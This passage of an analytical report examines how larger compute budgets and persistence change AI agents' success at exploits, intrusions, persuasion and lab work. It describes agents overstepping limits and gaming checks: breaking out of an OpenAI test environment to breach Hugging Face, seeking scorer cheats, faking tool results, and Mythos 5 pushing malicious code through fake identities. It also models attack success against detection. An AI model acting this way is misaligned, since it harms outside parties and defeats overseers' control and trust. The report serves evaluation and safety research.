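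The other reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original model had been weakest. But the original model may already have had some of these abilities and shown them only very rarely. For an assessor, an ability that appears once in 100,000 attempts differs little from one that doesn't exist, unless the agent can easily make that many attempts.

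The debate affects what repeated testing can show about future models. If training mostly makes rare solutions common, many attempts with today's model give an early view of what its successor will do in one attempt. If training also creates new abilities, those attempts will miss some of them. In either case, a budget cap that stops today's model from finishing a task may not stop the next model.

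### Are software flaws a matter of tokens or intelligence?

During 2026, security researchers and programmers argued about whether finding and exploiting software flaws had come to depend mainly on how many tokens someone can use. In January, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan had given agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code, and asked them to write exploits that worked despite various protections. They produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios. Heelan concluded that the number of tokens a group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, would soon limit its ability to develop exploits.

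Heelan said this holds only if the agent can search the possible solutions and check whether one works. Exploits are unusually easy to check, since an exploit either gives the attacker access or doesn't. The choice of model also mattered in the experiment. The agent based on GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.5 solved four.

The writer Drew Breunig went further in April, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. Bitcoin's proof of work makes participants use computation to try numbers until one happens to pass a test, so whoever can make more tries has the advantage. Breunig pointed to AISI's results on The Last Ones, where models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens. Breunig argued that if that continues, defenders must use more tokens to find flaws in their systems than attackers will use to exploit them.

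Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, replied in *AI Cybersecurity Is Not Proof of Work* that a model can produce only a limited number of meaningfully different ideas about a piece of code. Once it has produced them all, further runs repeat them, and the limit is the model's intelligence. In proof of work, by contrast, every try has some chance of success, so enough tries will always succeed.

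Sanfilippo's example was a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the OpenBSD operating system. The flaw combines several mistakes, each harmless alone. According to Sanfilippo, weak models sometimes pointed to one of the mistakes, but only because it resembled a common type of flaw, and they didn't understand how the mistakes combined. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report a problem, because they made fewer false guesses but still couldn't see the real flaw. A scorer who accepted any mention of the right line of code would have credited the weak models with the discovery.

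People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Heelan's agents already knew where the flaw was and could test each exploit. The Last Ones has a planted route and no defenders. In both cases, a model that is already good enough can make steady progress with a larger budget. Sanfilippo's example requires a model to notice that several facts belong together, with no partial success to guide it. Zero Energy had no planted route either, and the choice of model decided the outcome at the budget AISI allowed.

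Breunig assumes that p in the formula for repeated attempts is above zero for most flaws, while Sanfilippo assumes that it is zero for some flaws and models. In practice, the size of p matters more than whether it is zero. Suppose that each attempt uses 1 million tokens. If p is one in a thousand, an attacker needs about 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of success, which is little more than Carlini's compiler project used. If p is one in a billion, the attacker needs about 3,000 trillion tokens, so in practice the attacker can't succeed with that model.

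Evaluators could narrow the dispute by testing whether older models can find the flaws that newer ones have found, raising the token budget in steps and counting only working exploits as successes. The results would support Breunig's view if the older models found most of the flaws within an affordable number of tokens. They would support Sanfilippo's if the success rate levelled off while many flaws remained and new attempts only repeated earlier ideas.

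## Which dangerous tasks reward persistence

A larger budget can decide one task and be useless for another in the same field, as the dispute over software flaws shows. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of methods that spend more computation on each task, recommends grouping tests by how answers are evaluated as well as by subject. An assessor can group dangerous tasks in a similar way by asking five questions:

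1. Can the agent check whether a try succeeded?
2. How soon does it find out?
3. What does each try cost?
4. Can the agent undo a failed try and start again from the same point?
5. Can anyone notice a failed try?

The table gives typical answers for four kinds of dangerous work.

| | Developing an exploit offline | Breaking into a live network | Fraud and persuasion | Biological work in a laboratory |
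|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking success | Run the exploit | See whether access works | A payment proves fraud worked, but a change of opinion is hard to see | Laboratory tests |
| Time to find out | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Minutes to weeks | Days to months |
| Cost per try | Tokens and computing time | Tokens and the risk of exposure | Low for each person contacted | Materials, equipment and skilled labor |
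| Undoing a failure | Reset the software | Only partly, because logs remain | Rarely with the same person | No |
| Who might notice | Nobody at the target | The security team | The person, a bank or a platform | Suppliers or colleagues |

The time each try takes can, by itself, make a large difference to how useful persistence is. If each try has a 1% chance of success, it takes about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Those tries take 25 hours if each lasts five minutes, but more than 11 years if each lasts two weeks, unless someone can pay for many experiments at once.

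Most real attacks have several stages, and it is better to classify each stage separately. An attacker may spend weeks developing an exploit offline and an hour on the live network. A single rating for the whole attack would hide which stage benefits most from a larger budget.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee success. Irregular's FrontierCyber is a set of 226 challenges. Each gives a model a goal that the evaluator can verify on a real product, with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. The five questions show whether an agent can make many useful tries, but not whether any could work.

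### How much feedback adds

McFadyen and colleagues ran some tests both with and without telling the agent whether its answers were right. The value of this feedback varied greatly from test to test. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose from the first answer to the best answer in a run.

| Test | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Statistically significant effect of feedback on success |
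|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

Retrying helped on every test, even without feedback. The results in the last column leave open whether feedback helps on the last three tests. The difference on TerminalBench is slightly larger than the one on SWE-Bench Pro, but this could be due to chance.

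Tools probably explain part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents had no tools, so the verdict on each answer was their only new information. On the software and mathematics tests, they could run programs and check some of their own work. HealthBench doesn't fit, because its agents had no tools either, yet feedback added little. If the models lacked the medical knowledge, as the test's flat success curve may indicate, knowing that an answer was poor wouldn't have helped much.

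Feedback kept agents working, but it didn't get them to the answer sooner. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs contained slightly more submissions with feedback than without it.

McFadyen and colleagues think feedback on correctness is most realistic where answers can already be verified, such as by running code or checking a proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. An assessor should therefore use results with feedback when judging exploit development. For advice that the user can't test, the assessor should use results without feedback, scored on the last answer.

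### Attack and defence at the same cost

Better feedback may also help explain why extra budget can benefit attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack and defence tasks using the same harness. The attack tasks were the 39 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, a public test. In the defence tasks, an agent had to answer 31 questions about two simulated security incidents by searching a company's logs. It could also pay for outside information, such as the history of a website's ownership.

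Each agent attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and wasn't told its budget. The researchers then replayed the records to see what each agent would have scored with a limit of 80 cents.

| Model | Attack: 80 cents | Attack: full budget | Defence: 80 cents | Defence: full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
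| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

The attack columns give the share of challenges solved, and the defence columns give the share of available points. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, gained much more on attack than on defence. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, probably because it had already solved nearly all the attack challenges for less than 80 cents. Opus 4.8 also had little room to improve on defence.

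DeepSeek's defence result is the most informative because the model had plenty of room to improve. When the researchers doubled its spending limit to $4.20 in a separate run, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. It made 4,938 tool calls in that run, while Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603. Kassianik and colleagues explain that extra money on the attack tasks bought more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start, while on the defence tasks it often bought more searches after the agent had missed the crucial evidence. An agent can tell when an exploit has failed, but a log search can return plausible records even when the agent is looking in the wrong place.

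The attack tasks were also cheap. GPT-5.5's 117 attempts cost $42.47, or about 39 cents per success. The study reports $1.16 per solved challenge, apparently because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number solved in one. Raising DeepSeek's spending limit from 80 cents to $2.10 produced about 12 more successes at roughly $1.53 each, compared with 34 cents each under the lower limit. These figures exclude server and staff costs.

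The evidence on defence has two weaknesses. First, the incidents have been public for years, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 earned about half of the points from the questions alone, without any logs. A larger budget can't improve an answer that a model has memorized. Second, DeepSeek reached a separate limit of 250 messages in 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher budget, which may have hidden some benefit of the larger budget. Investigating incidents is also only one part of defence. Defenders can search their own software for flaws and test the repairs, which gives them the same fast feedback that attackers get.

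### The chance of succeeding before getting caught

On a live network, each failed try may alert someone. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that defenders notice each failed try with probability d and stop the attack. Let P be the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. The first try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without anyone noticing, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance P. Therefore

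P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1% and nobody notices a failure, d is zero and P is 1, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If defenders notice 5% of failures, P falls to about 17%, and the attack lasts about 17 tries on average before it succeeds or the defenders stop it.

| Success per try (p) | No detection | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
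|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

When both probabilities are small, only their ratio matters. If defenders are five times as likely to catch a try as the try is to succeed, the attacker wins about one time in six. A larger budget can't raise this figure. With a limit of k tries, the chance of success is

P × (1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^k)

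At p = 1% and d = 5%, this comes to 7.7% after 10 tries and 16.0% after 50. All tries after the 50th combined add less than one percentage point.

A more capable model raises p, and at d = 5%, raising p from 1% to 10% increases the attacker's chance of success from 17% to 69%. Models may not be improving as much at hiding. On Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was clearly better at exploiting flaws.

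The formula treats noticing an attack and stopping it as the same event, but defenders may ignore an alert or respond too late. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, four models typically made their first exploit after about 30 seconds. The target was deliberately vulnerable, and the study warns against treating that time as typical of AI attackers. Still, a security team that takes half an hour to react would not have stopped those exploits. Values of d are also scarce. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tested attacking agents but left for future work the question of how easily standard security tools detect them.

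Detection also protects a single organization better than a group of organizations. An attacker with a 17% chance against each of ten similar targets has an 84% chance of breaking into at least one, as long as an alarm at one doesn't warn the others. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents working across thousands of targets need only a small success rate to be profitable.

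### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can avoid most of this limit by rehearsing on it privately and resetting it after each failed exploit. The target's security team sees none of these failures, so d is zero during rehearsal.

Suppose each try on the copy has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit, and such an exploit works on the real target 80% of the time. After 300 private tries, the attacker has a 95% chance of having an exploit, and so a 76% chance of breaking in with the first live try. Without the copy, the attacker would have a 17% chance of breaking in at d = 5%, no matter how large the budget.

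Irregular saw GPT-6 Astra rehearse in this way. The model had found a flaw on a mobile device that let an app change text messages without permission. It tested the flaw on its own databases and confirmed that the exploit worked before using it on the target message.

Rehearsing an attack on a copy of the target's network is only as useful as the copy is accurate. Attackers can often obtain widely used software, but they can't easily reproduce a company's settings, passwords or staff. If the attack depends on them, the agent has to learn about them on the live network, where it risks detection. The target's security team can't see the rehearsal, but a company that hosts the model might notice it in its own records.

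### Do tests without defenders overstate persistence?

Much of the evidence that long runs help attackers comes from simulated networks without active defenders. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that agents on its ranges also face no penalty for setting off alerts, so these tests may overstate the value of persistence.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a defender directly. They ran an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on four simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending agent based on the same model. The table shows the results when the defender could reach the whole network.

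| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags within an hour | No flags in an hour |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags within an hour | No flags in an hour |
| Company network | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Two linked organizations | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions | No machines in about 7 hours |

In the attack on the two linked organizations, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained the attack 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for another six hours and gained nothing. On the company network, the defender detected thousands of failed logins and blocked the attacker's address, but the attacker eventually took control by persisting.

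The results probably exaggerate what defenders can do. The defender knew the last two networks in full and had a 30-minute head start on them. On the 30-machine network, it blocked traffic so strictly that nobody could reach the servers, which a real business couldn't accept. When the researchers put a single defender on one machine of that network, the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags. The comparison for the two organizations is also uneven because the defended run was much shorter. Without a defender, the attacker had reached only 3 and 8 machines in sessions of about 4 and 11 hours. Most of the comparisons rest on one run per condition. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security software.

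In *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up with more runs, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) also found that the outcome depended heavily on the network. They ran 20 contests of about six hours between attacking and defending agents. The attacker succeeded in all ten on a company network and in none of the ten on a military one. The researchers believe longer contests would have ended the same way, since the losing attackers had begun to repeat the same scans, but they didn't test this. Opus 4.6 was also already several months old.

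The objection therefore holds for the stages of an attack that touch a live network, but not for offline work. An assessor can roughly correct for this by counting the failed tries, m, that a successful run made on the live network. If each failure has a probability d of leading defenders to stop the attack, the chance that none of them would have done so is (1 − d)^m. A run with 40 such failures would have survived 45% of the time at d = 2%, and 13% at d = 5%. The correction may be too harsh, since an agent penalized for triggering alerts might work more quietly.

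### Fraud and persuasion

In fraud, a failed try usually makes the intended victim suspicious, so a larger budget is more useful for contacting new people than for pressing the same one. Success also doesn't end the attack. If each contact produces a victim with probability p, and each failed contact leads someone to shut down the scheme with probability d, the expected number of victims before the shutdown is

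p / (d × (1 − p))

With p = 0.1% and d = 0.01%, that is about ten victims. Making detection twice as likely would halve the number.

Persuasion gives an agent weaker feedback, because a person may not reveal a change of mind. One substitute is a model that predicts how people will react, which lets the agent test replies before sending them. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

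Choosing among replies added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models, but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models of the time. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over a basic instruction, with no search.

The experiment compared selection with no selection, so it doesn't show whether choosing among 1,000 replies would help more than choosing among 12. A larger search could also find replies that the reward model overrates. The models are also old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI had overtaken even skilled persuaders who had time to prepare and large cash incentives, but it didn't compare small search budgets with large ones. So there is some evidence that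 search makes AI more persuasive, but no success curve for persuasion like those for cyber tasks.

### Biological work that needs a laboratory

There is even less evidence for biology. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists biosecurity among the areas where more inference-time compute may increase the potential for misuse. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how an agent's ability to assist dangerous biological work changes with its budget. Cyber test results can't substitute for such a study, because an agent can test code in seconds but has to wait for someone to run a biology experiment.

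If an experiment takes two weeks, a laboratory running one at a time can complete 26 in a year. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. Giving the agent more tokens wouldn't speed up the experiments, and each failure would use up materials and might attract attention.

A larger budget could still help before the laboratory work begins. An agent might use it to read more papers, compare more plans and find errors, which would raise the chance that the first experiment works. If each of a year's 26 experiments had a 5% chance of success instead of 1%, the chance of at least one success would rise from 23% to 74%. The agent could also rehearse experiments in a computer simulation, but this would help only to the extent that the simulation predicted real results.

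Evaluators could measure the planning stage without a laboratory. They would give an agent several budgets and ask specialists to grade the resulting plans without knowing which budget was used for each. During the test, the agent should get no feedback on whether its plans are correct, since a real user couldn't get that feedback without doing the experiments.

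## What agents do when a task does not yield

A stuck agent can report failure, keep trying within its limits, falsely claim success, or look for a way around those limits. Because operators often leave long runs unattended, an assessor needs to know which of these the agent is likely to do, as well as what it is able to do.

### The chance of leaving the permitted route

The simplest model gives every stretch of work the same small chance of going wrong. Let h be the probability that an agent leaves the permitted route, meaning the methods and systems its operator allows, while it processes one million tokens. As with repeated attempts, the probability that it does so at least once in a run of T million tokens is

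P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 0.1%, an assumed value, P is 1% for a run of 10 million tokens, 9.5% for 100 million and 63% for a billion. Splitting the same work into shorter runs does not change the overall probability, just as restarts do not change the odds of a blind search. A limit on run length would therefore help only if it reduced the total work.

A constant rate is probably wrong, however. An agent tends to try the obvious permitted methods first, and if they fail, a growing share of the remaining options lies outside its limits. When the rate h(t) changes during a run, the formula becomes

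P = 1 − exp(−∫ h(t) dt), for t from 0 to T

Suppose the rate is 0.01% per million tokens for the first 20 million tokens of a run, and 0.5% after that, when the agent has run out of permitted ideas.

| Rate per million tokens | One run of 100 million | Five runs of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01%, then 0.5% after 20 million | 33% | 1% |

If the rate rises over the course of a run, five fresh starts are much safer than one long run, provided the agents can't share their discoveries.

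The average violation rate can rise late in runs even if it doesn't rise within any single run. If easy tasks carry little risk and end early, the runs still going are mostly on riskier tasks, so the average goes up. Differences between tasks can mislead in a similar way with time horizons. An evaluator therefore has to separate the effect of a run's length from the effect of its task's difficulty.

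### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI says it had been running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents worked in isolated environments, without the usual cyber safeguards, and some had budgets far beyond those of OpenAI's public products.

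The main events were these:

- **May:** During training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into an internal software store to get internet access, and failed. Other agents later left notes for each other in the store, and some reached the internet.
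- **June 26 to July 7:** Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the store. Staff investigated an alert on June 27 but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store broke down on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 8 to 10:** Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online.
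- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.
- **July 16 to 21:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on July 19, connected the two events the next day and made its role public on July 21.

The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

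OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, the setting that determines how much a model reasons. OpenAI concludes that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its environment and end up on the board. But participation would rise even if agents strayed at a constant rate, because a longer run contains more chances to stray. It would have to rise faster than that to show that agents became more prone to straying as they went on. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because OpenAI withheld the sizes of the agents' budgets.

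### The independent investigation

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Over six days, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. That means 6% of the agents used the board if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 2.4% if it launched 50,000.

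The two accounts agree that the events began with impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They give a higher figure for such tasks, citing an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, compared with the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have passed some impossible tasks by another method. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only the final answer.

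The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours and could have passed by submitting its answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate. An agent's persistence thus depends on what it thinks counts as success, and if it is mistaken, it can keep working long after it has what it needs.

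Most of the agents understood their limits, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Ethical concerns rarely changed what the others did, although one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering.

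The investigation has two weaknesses for judging persistence. First, the transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how many agents with impossible tasks reported failure and stopped, which is the comparison an assessor most needs. Second, the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

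### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

Later in July, AISI had an incident during a test on simulated networks. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the incident involved no escape from isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

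Of the ten runs that strayed, nine were among the 43 by Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the two models were equally prone to straying, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

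Anthropic's own cyber tests had produced violations far less often. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

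| Test | Runs or transcripts | With violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's first search | About 141,000 | 3 | 0.002% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted only cases of unauthorized access and many of its transcripts may come from runs without internet access. But they vary so widely that no single value of h could fit every model and setting. An assessor has to measure the rate for the agent and the kind of task in question.

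In October, Anthropic published a review of less serious cases from its tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
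- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The tasks Anthropic describes in detail were ordinary, such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. The impact was minimal, but the review shows that an agent can work around restrictions even without a cyber task or a multi-day budget. Anthropic believes clearer statements of what was allowed might have prevented some of the cases.

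### Four possible causes

A stuck agent may use methods it is not permitted to use because its run is long, its task is hard, training has rewarded such behavior, or nothing in its setup discourages it. All four conditions were present in OpenAI's incident.

The evidence for difficulty is the strongest. The solved and unsolved tasks belonged to the same test, so differences in training and safeguards are unlikely to explain why agents on the board discussed the unsolved ones so much more. Longer runs could explain part of the gap, because an agent usually stops once it solves its task. But if agents discussed tasks at a constant rate per token, they would have had to spend at least 47 times as many tokens on each unsolved task as on each solved one to produce the whole gap. That seems unlikely, though it is conceivable with very large budgets.

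An agent's belief that a task is impossible may matter as much as whether it is. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed within its limits. AISI thinks this encouraged violations, but it also saw violations in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so they don't occur only when a task is difficult.

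Training probably shaped what OpenAI's agents did once they were stuck. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had sometimes received a reward for going outside their task. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, which the website's interface didn't allow. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and got the reward. Such probing became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the research model.

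About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used that model. This figure alone doesn't show that the model was more prone to straying than Sol, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many agents of each kind it launched. No one has reported comparing it with an otherwise identical model that never received those rewards, and the outside investigators did not examine training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. According to the article, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

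After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. Replacing the lighter harness and system prompt it uses for research with those from its commercial products could reduce the rate of such attacks more than 100-fold. Assuming a starting rate of 0.1% per million tokens, a 100-fold reduction would lower the risk of an attack during a 100-million-token run from 9.5% to 0.1%. If the rate then stayed constant, the risk would reach 9.5% again in a run of 10 billion tokens.

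OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and says only that the tendency "can" fall this far, so the typical reduction may be smaller. Other evidence suggests that instructions alone don't always work. The ExploitGym prompt already told agents to use only the specified flaw, but the agents worked hard to get around that rule. AISI (2026) replayed its own incident in simulation and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

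These causes probably reinforce each other. A hard task gives the agent a reason to look for ways around its limits, and a large budget gives it time to search. Training and safeguards affect whether it acts on what it finds. A developer who tests an agent only on solvable tasks, or only with its commercial safeguards, could therefore miss the problem until someone uses the agent differently.

### Testing with impossible tasks

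An experiment can separate these causes by changing one at a time. It needs a simulated environment with no access to real systems, because the aim is to see what an agent does when it can break a rule.

1. Choose tasks that the agent can usually solve, and make an impossible version of each, for example by repairing the flaw it is supposed to exploit or removing a file it needs. Have specialists confirm that no permitted solution remains.
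2. Include a forbidden shortcut, such as a password to a simulated system that the instructions place off limits.
3. Give the agent a clear way to report that it can't complete the task.
4. Assign the runs at random to different budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens.
5. Repeat the test with the research setup and the commercial one, and if possible with versions of the model from before and after the training in question.
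6. Record whether each run ended in a permitted solution, an honest report of failure, a false claim of success, a violation or an exhausted budget.

The evaluator can then estimate the rate separately for each stretch of the run:

rate = first violations in the stretch / millions of tokens used in it by runs without an earlier violation

The table shows invented results for 100 runs on impossible tasks, assuming that runs end at a steady rate within each stretch.

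| Stretch of the run | Runs at the start | Violations | Honest reports of failure | Tokens used | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 million | 100 | 1 | 9 | 950 million | 0.11% |
| 10 to 50 million | 90 | 12 | 18 | 3,000 million | 0.40% |
| 50 to 100 million | 60 | 15 | 15 | 2,250 million | 0.67% |

In this example, 42 agents reported failure honestly, 28 broke the rules and 30 used up their budgets. Since every task was impossible, the rising rate can't come from mixing easy and impossible tasks. It could still come from differences among the impossible tasks, which the evaluator can check by comparing runs on the same task.

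Evaluators should count honest reports of failure separately, because a low rate of violations doesn't prove good conduct. An agent might avoid the forbidden shortcut but falsely claim success. Another might report failure on every difficult task, so evaluators should also count how often an agent gives up on the solvable versions.

Confirming a low violation rate takes many tokens. The 3/n rule for a string of failed attempts applies here too, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% per million tokens takes 3 billion tokens without a violation, or 30 runs of 100 million. Confirming a rate 100 times lower would take 300 billion tokens. Impossible tasks with a tempting shortcut make violations more common, so evaluators can find a problem with fewer tokens, but the resulting rate won't apply to everyday work.

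An agent can also look better than it is because it recognizes a test or tampers with the evidence. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them apparently small trials. Evaluators should therefore keep records where the agent can't change them.

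### Training agents to give up

OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and failures, and to discourage unsafe behavior during training. The difficulty is that an agent seldom knows whether a task is impossible or merely hard. Let q be the share of tasks that are impossible, and S(t) the share of solvable tasks that the agent has solved after t tokens. If it is still stuck at that point, the chance that its task is impossible is

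q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − S(t)))

Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible, and the agent solves 60% of the rest within 10 million tokens and 90% within 50 million. An agent still stuck after 10 million tokens has a 41% chance of facing an impossible task. After 50 million, the chance is 74%, so about a quarter of the stuck agents could still succeed with more work.

Making every agent give up after 10 million tokens would therefore be costly. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agents would lose the 234 that they would have solved between 10 and 50 million tokens. The number of violations avoided depends on the rate in that part of the run:

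| Rate per million tokens | Violations avoided | Solved tasks lost per violation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | About 62 | About 4 |
| 0.1% | About 16 | About 14 |
| 0.004% | Fewer than 1 | About 350 |

The last row applies the 100-fold reduction from safeguards to the figures in the first row. If safeguards work that well, making agents give up early is hard to justify unless the violations are very serious.

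An agent that can tell impossible tasks from hard ones would lose far fewer solved tasks. Suppose that after 10 million tokens it gives up on 80% of the impossible tasks and 5% of the solvable ones it has not yet solved. It would lose about 12 solved tasks per 1,000 and, at a violation rate of 0.4%, avoid about 27 violations.

Recognizing an impossible task isn't enough, however. Many of OpenAI's agents correctly concluded that their tasks were impossible and went on looking for ways to cheat. Their training may have given them little reason to stop. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns r, and an agent loses c points if it gets caught cheating. If cheating succeeds with probability w and otherwise leads to detection, it pays on average whenever

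w − (1 − w) × c > r

When r and c are both zero, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. When r = 0.1 and c = 1, cheating is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 55% of the time.

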